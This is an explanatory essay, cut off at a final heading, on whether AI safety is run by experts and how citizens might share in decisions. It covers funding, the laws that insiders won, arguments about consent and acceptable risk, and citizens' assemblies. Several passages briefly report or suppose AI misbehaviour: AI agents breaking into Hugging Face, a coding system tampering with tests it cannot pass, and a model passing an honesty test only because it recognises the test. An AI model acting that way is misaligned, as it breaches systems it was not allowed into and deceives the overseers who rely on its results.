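# Expert Rule, Democratic Participation and Social Movements Against AI

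## In what sense is AI safety run by experts?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from AI systems, especially very capable future ones. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives a recent example. After AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the company called in outside analysts, including the nonprofit Redwood Research. Much of the field works on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. For example, a coding system rewarded for passing tests is misaligned in a small way if it learns to tamper with the tests when it cannot fix the code.

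The largest-scale worry is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which is capable enough to turn everything, including people, into paperclips. Such a machine would be a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work.

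The boundaries of AI safety are disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that safety researchers and organisations do not talk as if every project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. Research on biased hiring software, for example, aims to reduce such harm but is usually called AI ethics. In practice, "AI safety experts" are a narrower group than experts on the harms of AI.

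Technocracy is decision-making in which authority rests on expertise rather than election or public consent, as when a central bank sets interest rates. Democratic participation is any way in which ordinary people influence a decision, from voting to protest. A social movement is sustained collective action by people outside formal power to bring about or prevent a change. One example is the British campaign against the slave trade, which formed its committee in 1787 and won an Act of Parliament abolishing the trade in 1807.

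People can try to change the course of AI through an inside game of jobs in companies and government, expert advice and private access, or through an outside game of public pressure, such as protests, boycotts, strikes and elections. A researcher who joins Google DeepMind's safety team is playing the inside game. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts an example of the outside game, Michaël Trazzi's week-long hunger strike outside DeepMind's London offices in 2025.

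AI safety advocates have mostly sought influence from within institutions, and critics often complain that experts run the field. This can mean that experts do the research, choose which dangers get money and attention, or decide what companies build and what governments allow. People easily confuse these claims, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

### From web forums to government institutes

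The field of AI safety started online. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) 25 years ago, and his writings, including a very long Harry Potter fan fiction, drew in many of today's leading researchers, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Many of them met on LessWrong, a web forum where alignment researchers still post findings that other scientists would send to a journal. Universities mostly avoided the subject. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics thought it "very fringe". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a far larger audience and became a *New York Times* bestseller. Two years later, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley.

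Money for AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and that took up AI risk well before other donors did. Its best-known funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried also gave heavily through his FTX Future Fund, until his exchange went bankrupt. DeepMind and OpenAI hired safety researchers and gave them resources that no university could match. Governments were the last to get involved. Britain set up an institute for testing AI models in 2023 and recruited some of its staff from the companies, and other countries followed. About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Neither figure includes the many academics who work on safety elsewhere.

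For most of this time the field's members avoided publicity. They feared that if the world heard superintelligence was possible and dangerous, companies and governments would notice only that it was possible, and would race to build it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* grants that events partly bore them out, since Bostrom's bestseller helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But this episode does not clearly support discretion, because the readers who responded by starting a company were technologists, the kind of people the field was already talking to in private. Worries about safety also played some part in the founding of DeepMind and Anthropic. Keeping the public out did not prevent a race, and nobody can show whether more publicity would have started one sooner.

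### How closed the circle is

Some of the sharpest complaints that AI safety is insular come from people in the field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, which included a question about whether the community had made any big mistakes. Nine said it had relied too much on abstract argument. Eight thought it was too insular because it had dismissed AI ethics, neglected universities and the social sciences, and used jargon. Three said it had underrated the public and legislation because it had long assumed that only a technical solution could work. Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, said an outsider would struggle to tell the field's good intentions from deliberate power-seeking, since both lead to the same behaviour.

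These numbers are weak statistical evidence because the question invited criticism, the 17 respondents were not a random sample, and those who didn't mention insularity may still have thought the field was insular. But the answers do show that some people near the centre of the field share the outsiders' complaint.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how the AI safety community sustains itself. It gives the hypothetical example of a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a career to reduce AI risk, takes a job at an AI company, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums where they started. Web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions reinforce one another. The people who produce the evidence that AI is dangerous have often entered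 the field through a community that already believed it. That does not make the evidence wrong, but it is a reason to want it checked by people who came to the subject another way.

This checking has been patchy. Krueger reported in 2023 that researchers outside universities gave reasons such as "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me" for staying away from mainstream conferences. Their choice is defensible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a long time in AI, and that overworked reviewers increasingly delegate their reviews to ChatGPT. A small organisation that works with people it already knows also avoids having to vet strangers.

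AI safety research has become more open since Ahmed and colleagues wrote. It made up 0.3% of accepted papers at the three main machine learning conferences in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, and most of the growth came from researchers with no visible tie to the dedicated safety organisations or their funders. Universities and companies also overlap. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology paper, traces how individual researchers with credentials from both connect them.

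The line between safety and ethics is much firmer. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on either subject, and mapped their co-authorships. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with the roughly 50% expected if two groups of similar size mixed at random. About half of these authors had used both fields' keywords, however, so the subjects overlap more than the collaborations do. Ethics researchers kept to their own field almost as much as safety researchers did, and 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the links between the fields.

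Concentration is plainest in the funding. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers thirteen funders, of which these are the six largest by expected giving in 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
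| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |

Coefficient supplied 72% of the listed money in 2025 and expects to supply a little over half in 2026. Both shares are approximate, because some grants appear in two rows and the $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. Counting organisations also doesn't show how few people fund them. Coefficient's main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn provided the rest.

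These donors do a good deal to set the research agenda. Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research rather than through applications, and in September 2026 it published a list of projects for which it wanted founders. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to read a model's inner workings) "misguided" and blamed it on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Individual organisations can depend heavily on one funder. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone on its donor list, *Funders*. Such dependence does not always prevent criticism. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which has criticised the field's insularity at length.

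The next large increase in funding may come from the AI companies' own shareholders. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. Stan infers that independent scrutiny of these companies is coming to depend on their valuations. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, though much of it may go to other causes. Some funders have tried to protect their independence. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient by default passes any equity it acquires in AI companies to an anti-malaria charity. These rules address a funder's own stake in a company, but they don't help a grantee that can't risk offending its one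 large donor.

The field's social make-up also draws criticism. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) summarises the criticism from AI ethics that a group of mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds will overlook harms to other people. It presents this criticism as part of a dispute between two caricatures, and warns that real opinions about AI do not divide into two camps. According to Transformer, there were still few women in the field in spring 2026, particularly in technical roles. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* found that the share of women and non-binary people among applicants to MATS, a leading training programme for new alignment researchers, grew modestly from cohort to cohort.

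### What the inside game won

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included transparency requirements, and Transformer counts it among the tangible results of insider work. President Trump rescinded it on his first day in office, in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 included rules that safety advocates working within regulatory bodies had championed, on transparency and on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. By late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the Act.

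The British institute has held up better. It hired well from the leading companies, tested their models and inspired a network of similar bodies abroad. It now also runs a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, with backers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. That is a success for the strategy of working within government and industry, but also a sign of how close the institute has become to the companies it inspects.

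In the United States, the longer-lasting gains have come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

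These laws should outlast Biden's order because a new governor cannot repeal a statute alone, although Congress could still override them. Their requirements are modest. Developers must write down their safety policies, report serious incidents and, in Illinois, allow audits, but the laws do not require them to get permission before training a more capable model.

Insiders also now compete with more and richer groups for politicians' attention, so their credibility as experts carries less influence than it once did. Leading the Future, a network of political fundraising committees whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and oppose those who do not.

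### Who makes the decisions

Company executives make most of the decisions that bear on AI risk, including when to train a larger model, whether to release it, and how much computing power the safety team may use. Safety researchers inside the companies sometimes persuade the executives, who are free to refuse. Transformer credits these researchers with securing significant computing power for alignment work. Outside investigators depend on the companies in much the same way. Redwood Research looked into the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI brought it in.

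Executives' preferences also shape the research itself. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before publication, commenting mostly on how findings would look and rarely on their rigour. Researchers learned to avoid projects they did not expect to be approved, the former employee said. This is one anonymous account of one company. If it is typical, even the claim that experts set the research agenda is only partly true of experts employed by companies.

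In government, elected politicians and the officials who answer to them hold authority. Experts helped shape Biden's order, but Trump did not need their consent to cancel it. "Technocracy" therefore fairly describes how AI safety chooses and carries out much of its research, if donors are counted among the technocrats, but not who controls AI. No panel of alignment researchers sets the pace of AI development the way economists at a central bank set the interest rate.

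Anthropic is the hardest case for this distinction. Researchers who thought OpenAI was too careless about safety left to found it, and some of the people who now decide what it builds are AI safety experts by any ordinary standard. But they have the power to decide because they run the company. A researcher at a nonprofit who knows as much about alignment can publish a warning about Anthropic's next model but has no vote on its release.

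## What is the case against leaving AI risk to experts?

Nearly everyone on Earth has as little say over Anthropic's next model as that nonprofit researcher. Critics object on four grounds: consent, because people who face a grave danger deserve a say in whether anyone takes that risk; values, because deciding how much danger to accept is not a technical question; knowledge, because a small group of similar people overlooks things; and capture, because experts defer to whoever pays them. These objections call for different remedies. A more varied set of experts would address the knowledge objection but not the consent one, and independent funding would help only with capture.

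### Consent

1. People who face a grave risk are entitled to a say in whether anyone imposes it on them.
2. If advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, everyone alive faces that risk.
3. So everyone is entitled to a say in whether and how companies build it.

The first premise is a narrow version of what political theorists call the principle of affected interests. The best-known form of the principle, from the American political scientist Robert Dahl's *After the Revolution?* (1970), is that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. The critics extend it to AI companies, which is reasonable if a company's decisions can affect people as deeply as a government's can.

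Without some limit, the principle would give people power over decisions that should not be theirs. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim and votes on everything built there. The Muslims want a mosque. The Catholics believe it belongs to a false religion that sends people to hell, so they would probably vote it down. They believe the mosque affects them very gravely, but few believers in liberal democracy would give them a veto.

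The obvious repair is to limit the principle to serious physical danger that people cannot avoid by staying away, which would exclude the mosque but still cover a superintelligence. Masley accepts something close to this. He thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons, and he worries that AI could impose existential risks "that citizens never signed up for". But the argument then depends on the second premise, so critics who think AI could never cause a catastrophe cannot use it. Those who do use it rely on the warnings of the same experts whose authority they want to limit.

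### Acceptable risk

1. Whether to take a risk depends on how likely the harm is and on how much harm is acceptable for what benefit.
2. Expertise in AI helps with the likelihood but gives nobody special authority over what is acceptable.
3. So AI experts cannot settle alone whether to take the risk.

Experts do propose acceptable levels of risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends developing AI slowly enough to make existential risk negligible, for example under 0.001% per century. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) starts from the rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be for us to safely ignore it. He then turns to commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights. Price offers this rate as a very crude upper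 bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species.

Whether the two figures match depends on what counts as a flight. A risk of 0.001% per century is one in ten million per year, which matches Price's bound if each year counts as a flight. If each release of a powerful model counts instead, a company that releases ten models a year is allowed ten times that risk. Nothing in AI research determines which unit is right. Air passengers also choose to board and get a journey in return, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill even people who never touch a chatbot. The risk that passengers tolerate is therefore weak evidence of what those people would tolerate.

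Physicists had a similar problem with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island, because of a remote worry that its collisions could destroy the Earth. One group calculated an upper bound on the probability. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that a risk as high as that bound would be unacceptable even after counting the benefits of the experiments. Guidelines for nuclear waste and other hazards commonly use a limit of one in a million. The paper responds to the objection that stricter limits are utopian by arguing that they are feasible in some cases, though they might delay or rule out some interesting experiments. Only physicists could calculate the bound, but that did not make them the right people to accept it on everyone's behalf, particularly since their profession wanted the experiments.

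Almost every moral view condemns extinction, but people with different values can still disagree about how much to sacrifice to prevent it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, and finds that the world invests alarmingly little in AI safety under a wide variety of assumptions. There would be little need to ask the public about its values if every plausible set of values also supported the same amount of caution. But two people who both want more spent on safety can disagree over whether to delay a useful technology by six months or by twenty years.

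### A release with a 1% chance of catastrophe

Suppose a company wants to release a new model, and its safety team says the release has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Deciding whether to release it involves several questions, and experts have more authority on some than on others.

| Question | Can experts settle it? |
|---|---|
| What can the model do, and which safeguards fail under testing? | Largely |
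| Is 1% the right figure? | Partly |
| How far would a year of further safety work reduce it? | Partly |
| How many lives would an earlier release save? | Partly, with help from medicine and economics |
| Is the benefit worth the risk? | No |
| May the company impose the risk on people who have not agreed to it? | No |

The 1% is a judgement, since nobody can release the model a thousand times and count how often it causes a catastrophe. *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* finds that people who work on existential risk often cite estimates based on poor applications of a method when better ones exist. Some judgements are still better than others, and the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows why it makes sense to listen to engineers on the factual questions. Price recalls that before the explosion, NASA's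 managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. Engineers at the firm that supplied the booster seals argued for hours against launching in freezing weather, but their own managers overruled them under pressure from NASA.

An example with invented numbers shows where their knowledge runs out. Suppose the new model has a 1% chance of killing eight billion people, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Suppose also that it would lead to medicines that prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths from all causes each year, so that each year of delay means 6 million more deaths. If a year of safety work would cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%, it would avoid 8 million expected deaths, and waiting would save more lives. If it would cut the risk only to 0.95%, it would avoid 4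 million, and releasing the model now would save more. The answer depends on a difference of a twentieth of a percentage point, which only specialists have any hope of estimating.

But counting lives in this way is itself a moral choice. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will want to wait in both cases. A patient with a terminal illness might accept a risk much higher than 1%. Someone who thinks it wrong to gamble with other people's lives without asking them will reject the release whatever the calculation shows. The company may also be wrong to consider this release alone, because it will want to release another model next year. Ten such releases, if their risks were independent, would carry a 9.6% chance of at least one catastrophe.

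### The "techno-utopian approach"

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who then worked at existential-risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, argue that their field answered many of these moral questions without admitting it. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, call its dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to Bostrom's early papers. It combines three beliefs:

- Transhumanism: there is value in exploring forms of life beyond the human, such as enhanced bodies or digital minds.
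- Total utilitarianism: the right act is the one that produces the most well-being in total, so a future with more happy people in it is better.
- Strong longtermism: in some situations, we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

They present this as an ideal type, and accept that many writers hold only parts of it.

Their main complaint is that the definition of existential risk incorporates these beliefs. Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. On that definition, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if it had died out in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They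 cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes total utilitarianism.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more neutrally, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe, then work out what that potential is in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify threats to our potential without first having some idea of what it is.

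They also criticise the field's methods. Its best-known books list hazards and discuss which could kill everyone, whereas disaster researchers study how a hazard combines with people's exposure, vulnerability and response. For example, a fairly small volcanic eruption can be catastrophic if it hits critical infrastructure. Researchers in the field also multiply tiny probabilities by astronomical numbers of future people, which led Bostrom to conclude that even the smallest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives. Its leading writers also tend to treat new technology as unstoppable. Ord rated AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years and acknowledged that slowing it could help, but recommended research into safe AI instead of a moratorium.

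Cremer and Kemp also worry that attempts to prevent a catastrophe could cause one. Fear of nuclear war led the United States to build a vast system of secrecy and to give one person the power to launch its nuclear weapons. Bostrom has described a world where everyone must wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones as protection against dangerous inventions. He published the idea in a policy journal with a list of policy implications, though some readers take it as a thought experiment. Cremer and Kemp think voters would be unlikely to approve measures like these, and they see that as a reason to consult voters.

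They propose that researchers separate the science of catastrophe from the ethical question of which futures are worth having, state their assumptions openly, borrow methods from climate science and disaster research, and recruit people with different backgrounds and values. They also want recommendations to go before deliberative assemblies and wait for approval from ordinary citizens, who will bear the risk.

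Readers in the effective altruism community disagreed sharply about the paper, partly in the comments on Cremer's forum post announcing it, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. One commenter, Rubi, thought the paper was too broad and didn't argue enough for its claims. Rubi asked why it left out the case for "differential technological development" (building protective technologies before dangerous ones) and the difficulty of including future generations in a democracy. The authors replied that they had set out to list open questions, and that nobody holds other papers in the field to such a high standard.

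Rubi's point about future generations needs a better answer than it got. Extinction would affect the unborn more than anyone, and they cannot vote, but they did not appoint the experts either. Present voters are reasonable proxies for them on extinction, since those voters would die too. They are much less reliable proxies when the harms fall mainly on their descendants.

The paper's strongest point is about definitions, and it has less force against concern about AI in particular. The worked example above did not depend on digital minds or trillions of descendants. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive is alarming on almost any moral view. The charge that the field will not consider stopping is also out of date. Price notes that in March 2023 many leading AI scientists signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

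### Knowledge

1. People with similar backgrounds tend to overlook the same dangers and the same methods.
2. The people who study catastrophic risk from AI have similar backgrounds.
3. So a more varied group would judge the risk better.

Cremer and Kemp draw theoretical support for this from Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed mathematically and in simulations that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones. The best solvers tend to think alike, so they get stuck in the same place. The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses this result to argue that inclusive democracies should, on average, make better decisions than even a wise few.

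Hong and Page's model assumes that everyone can recognise a better answer once someone finds it. That is plausible for engineering faults but much less so for the future of humanity, and it is hard to reconcile with the argument from values, which is that people disagree about what counts as a better answer. Even where the model fits, it does not obviously support involving the general public, because a panel of computer scientists, epidemiologists, sociologists and disaster planners would provide plenty of variety without a public vote.

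The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, want something like this broader expertise. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), in *Science*, they argued that researchers could not answer critical questions through the field's prevailing technical agenda. They noted that big companies were reportedly investing in that agenda while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They called for a "sociotechnical" approach. Lazar describes this in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as placing the risks of a technical system within the social systems around it. For example, a diagnostic model might pass every laboratory test and still be dangerous in a hospital where tired staff have stopped checking its advice. In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a meeting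 at Stanford between safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability in AI. The participants came from industry and academia, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), so the discussion was still among experts.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) goes further and argues that a system cannot be safe for everyone it affects unless citizens continue to participate. It proposes formal channels for dissent before, during and after developers decide which values to build in. This is the best reply to the suggestion that a broader panel of experts would be enough. The patients and nurses in that hospital may notice the problem before experts in any field have a name for it. But they know much more about what is happening to them than about whether a future model might deceive its makers. The argument from knowledge is therefore a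 stronger case for consulting varied experts and users than for putting AI risk to a popular vote.

### Capture

1. Experts on AI risk depend on AI companies or a few donors for their jobs and grants.
2. People who depend on a funder tend to avoid conclusions that the funder would dislike.
3. So their advice will lean towards their funders' views, and outsiders will struggle to tell when it does.

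The concentration of money described earlier supports the first premise. The most striking testimony for the second is Cremer's forum post. She wrote that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that some people, often senior scholars, had tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared offending funders such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked her privately but asked her not to name them.

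Several funders quickly replied in public. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, said he was sorry to hear it and offered to fund in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas. Another grantmaker promised that such criticism would not count against anyone. A third person replied that whoever had predicted trouble did not speak for Open Philanthropy. One reader asked whether the threat to funding had been real or imagined. Nothing in the exchange shows that any funder retaliated.

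That only partly answers the charge, because junior researchers may censor themselves if they merely believe a funder might retaliate, and according to Cremer, some of their senior colleagues believed this. Still, this is one side's account of a bitter dispute, and it includes no names. It shows that the problem can arise but not how often it does.

The direction of the bias is also unclear. Researchers who depend on AI companies have reason to play down the danger, while those who depend on donors worried about extinction have reason to play it up. Handing the decision to politicians doesn't remove the problem, since they need donors too, and the AI industry can afford large donations. The argument from capture supports more varied funding and disclosure of interests at least as strongly as it supports more democracy.

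In *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, the writer Kenan Malik (2024) makes a more political version of the charge. He uses the term "Egbert manoeuvre" for the claim that a technology is too dangerous for democratic control and must stay in the hands of a few. The name comes from H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which atomic war leads to a benevolent world dictatorship and England's King Egbert remarks that the governed will show their consent by their silence. Malik's main example is OpenAI. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk in an early email that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup". When the company later hid how ChatGPT worked, Sutskever cited the harm that malicious users could do.

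In March 2024, Malik also thought that AI models had negligible understanding of the world and were not about to extinguish humanity. Progress since then has badly weakened the first claim. His political point does not depend on either claim, since a danger can be real and still be a convenient excuse. The point applies to companies that cite the danger as a reason to keep control themselves, but not to the scientists who signed the 2023 letter publicly asking those companies to stop.

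### In defence of expertise

The public makes mistakes, and defenders of expertise have examples. Shortly after Cremer and Kemp's paper appeared, the forum user freedomandutility (2021), in *Technocracy vs populism*, described the dispute as one between technocracy and decisions based on public opinion, and complained that effective altruists favoured technocracy without thinking it through. A commenter, Taymon, replied with a poll in which nearly 70% of Americans wanted "aggressive" action on climate change but only a third would pay an extra $100 a year in tax for it. Those answers may be inconsistent, though some respondents could have thought somebody else should pay. Taymon also cited William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary fight against the slave trade, as a case where the technocrats were right. He is an odd example, because a mass petitioning campaign supported him.

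Taymon's better evidence is a 2009 study in which the economist Daron Acemoglu and others treated the First French Empire as a natural experiment and found that broadly technocratic policies got better results. Even Taymon considers it only very weak support for technocracy in general and would judge each policy on its own merits.

Cremer and Kemp reply that the public mostly errs towards caution. Surveys find little support for using nuclear weapons, and experts more often complain that people are too frightened of nuclear power and genetically modified food. If that pattern holds for AI, public control would make a catastrophe less likely but would also mean giving up some useful technology. Anyone who thinks AI will soon cure major diseases will consider that a serious loss.

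Complexity and speed are better reasons to rely on experts. Few voters could tell whether a model passed an honesty test because it is honest or only because it recognised the test, and a company may have to decide on a release within weeks. But elected governments can set a safety standard in advance and leave inspectors to apply it, as they do with aircraft. The public then has a say in how much risk is acceptable, while experts measure the risk.

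Some information is too dangerous to share widely. *Democratising AI* gives the example of an AI tool that its users could easily repurpose to discover new toxins for chemical weapons, and suggests staged release as a more cautious way to widen access. But citizens don't need access to such a tool, or to the toxins it could discover, to decide whether a company may sell it. The decision is harder when the evidence of danger would also show people how to cause harm. A small vetted group then has to examine that evidence on the public's behalf, as legislators on intelligence committees do with state secrets.

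The political philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He thinks the demand rests on weak grounds, and he would leave governing AI to existing political institutions. On this view, voters already have a say because they elect legislatures that could regulate AI companies. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, list eight sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions, though they allow that democratising AI may have real drawbacks. Himmelreich's position is persuasive for many everyday uses of AI within one country, but much weaker for existential risk, because a catastrophe would also kill people in Kenya and Brazil, who have no vote in American elections.

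Masley also suspects that many people who call for democratic AI assume the public secretly agrees with them. He argues that if Americans voted on the values of chatbots, the chatbots would become far more conservative and might take a kinder view of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, whom more Americans like than dislike. He quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, described Google's attempt to set up an outside ethics board with nine independent members and no power to block anything. Campaigners demanded the removal of one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her remarks about gay and transgender people. By Suleyman's account, three other members stepped down, then James did, and the board fell apart within a week. Google's parent company, Alphabet, grew wary and dropped a separate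 plan to turn DeepMind into a company legally required to consider all its stakeholders.

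## Can citizens be given a say through assemblies and consultations?

The members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lot. They study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Choosing them by lot avoids the kind of dispute over an appointment that ended Google's ethics board, whose members the company had picked. In a consultation, a government or company asks for comments, and anyone who hears about it can send some.

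### How an assembly works

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes assemblies to decide what companies may do with people's data, describes the usual steps from lottery to recommendation. The French Citizens' Convention on Climate of 2019, from which Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, draws lessons for AI, is a good example of the whole process:

1. Organisers invite a random sample of the population, then hold a second lottery among those who accept, so that the final group resembles the country. The French convention had 150 members, balanced by gender, age, social background, education, region and type of place.
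2. Members learn about the subject from experts. The French members had help from legal and technical specialists.
3. Members deliberate, usually in small groups with moderators. In France, five groups covered transport, food, consumption, housing, and work and production. The convention met for seven sessions over several months and paid its members, including for lost earnings.
4. Members agree on recommendations. The French members had to find socially just ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, and they produced 149 proposals.
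5. Whoever commissioned the assembly responds. President Macron had promised to send the proposals "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into force. The government's climate law of 2021 watered down several of them, and most never took effect in their original form.

The 150 members, who had no special training, turned an emissions target into draft laws. But they sometimes felt that the experts were steering them, particularly when the advice conflicted with their own priorities. Campaigners lobbied them near the venue. Other citizens sent more than 1,000 suggestions online, which the members had little time to consider.

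Brazil consulted the public on its AI bill but did not use a citizens' panel. A commission spent about 240 days on meetings, seminars and public hearings, a Senate committee later worked in 85 amendments, and the Senate passed the bill in December 2024. Ter-Minassian found it unclear whether the public's comments had changed the text. *Lost in Translation* (2025) reports that the governments of Australia, Colombia and the United States also invited comments on AI risk, but did little to publicise the invitation or give people the information they needed to respond.

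In May 2026 California opened an online programme, Engaged California, to every resident, and it published the results in October. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants most wanted to hold AI companies accountable for harm, to protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and to set rules for where and how AI can be used safely. The recommendations will "help guide" policy, so they do not bind the state. Participants also volunteered, so their views on AI may differ a good deal from those of other residents.

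### Did an assembly write Taiwan's deepfake law?

Taiwan has the boldest claim to have turned a public deliberation on AI into law. On 23 March 2024 its Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online deliberative poll, which is shorter than a citizens' assembly and also tracks how opinions change with discussion. The ministry's *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* reports that the government sent 200,000 random text messages and got 1,760 valid replies. In the end 447 people met in 44 groups, twelve of them made up of people who worked in digital jobs. Seven experts had advised on the reading material, and software managed speaking time and encouraged quieter members to talk. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which helped run the event, lists four questions: one on whether large platforms should regulate themselves or face more government supervision, and three on how platforms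 should use AI against false information.

Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, says more than 85% of participants were happy with the resulting package of policies. Tang says the package became law and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025. According to Melbourne Asia Review, the law, passed in July 2024, fines social media platforms that fail to remove content such as fake celebrity endorsements.

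But the day before the event, the Taipei Times (2024) reported that the interior ministry was already drafting a special anti-fraud law. The digital ministry claimed less for the event than Tang does. It said only that the event would "correspond" to the draft, and described the participants' views as "important references" for policy. The deliberation may still have helped. No party had a majority in the legislature, and Tang credits the deliberation with giving legislators a comprehensive package they could pass quickly.

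The fall in scams had other causes too. DKI APCSS's *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* describes a campaign across government departments that included AI tools for detecting fraud and a website for reporting scam advertisements. Nobody has separated the effect of the deliberation from the effects of these measures.

### What the AI companies tried

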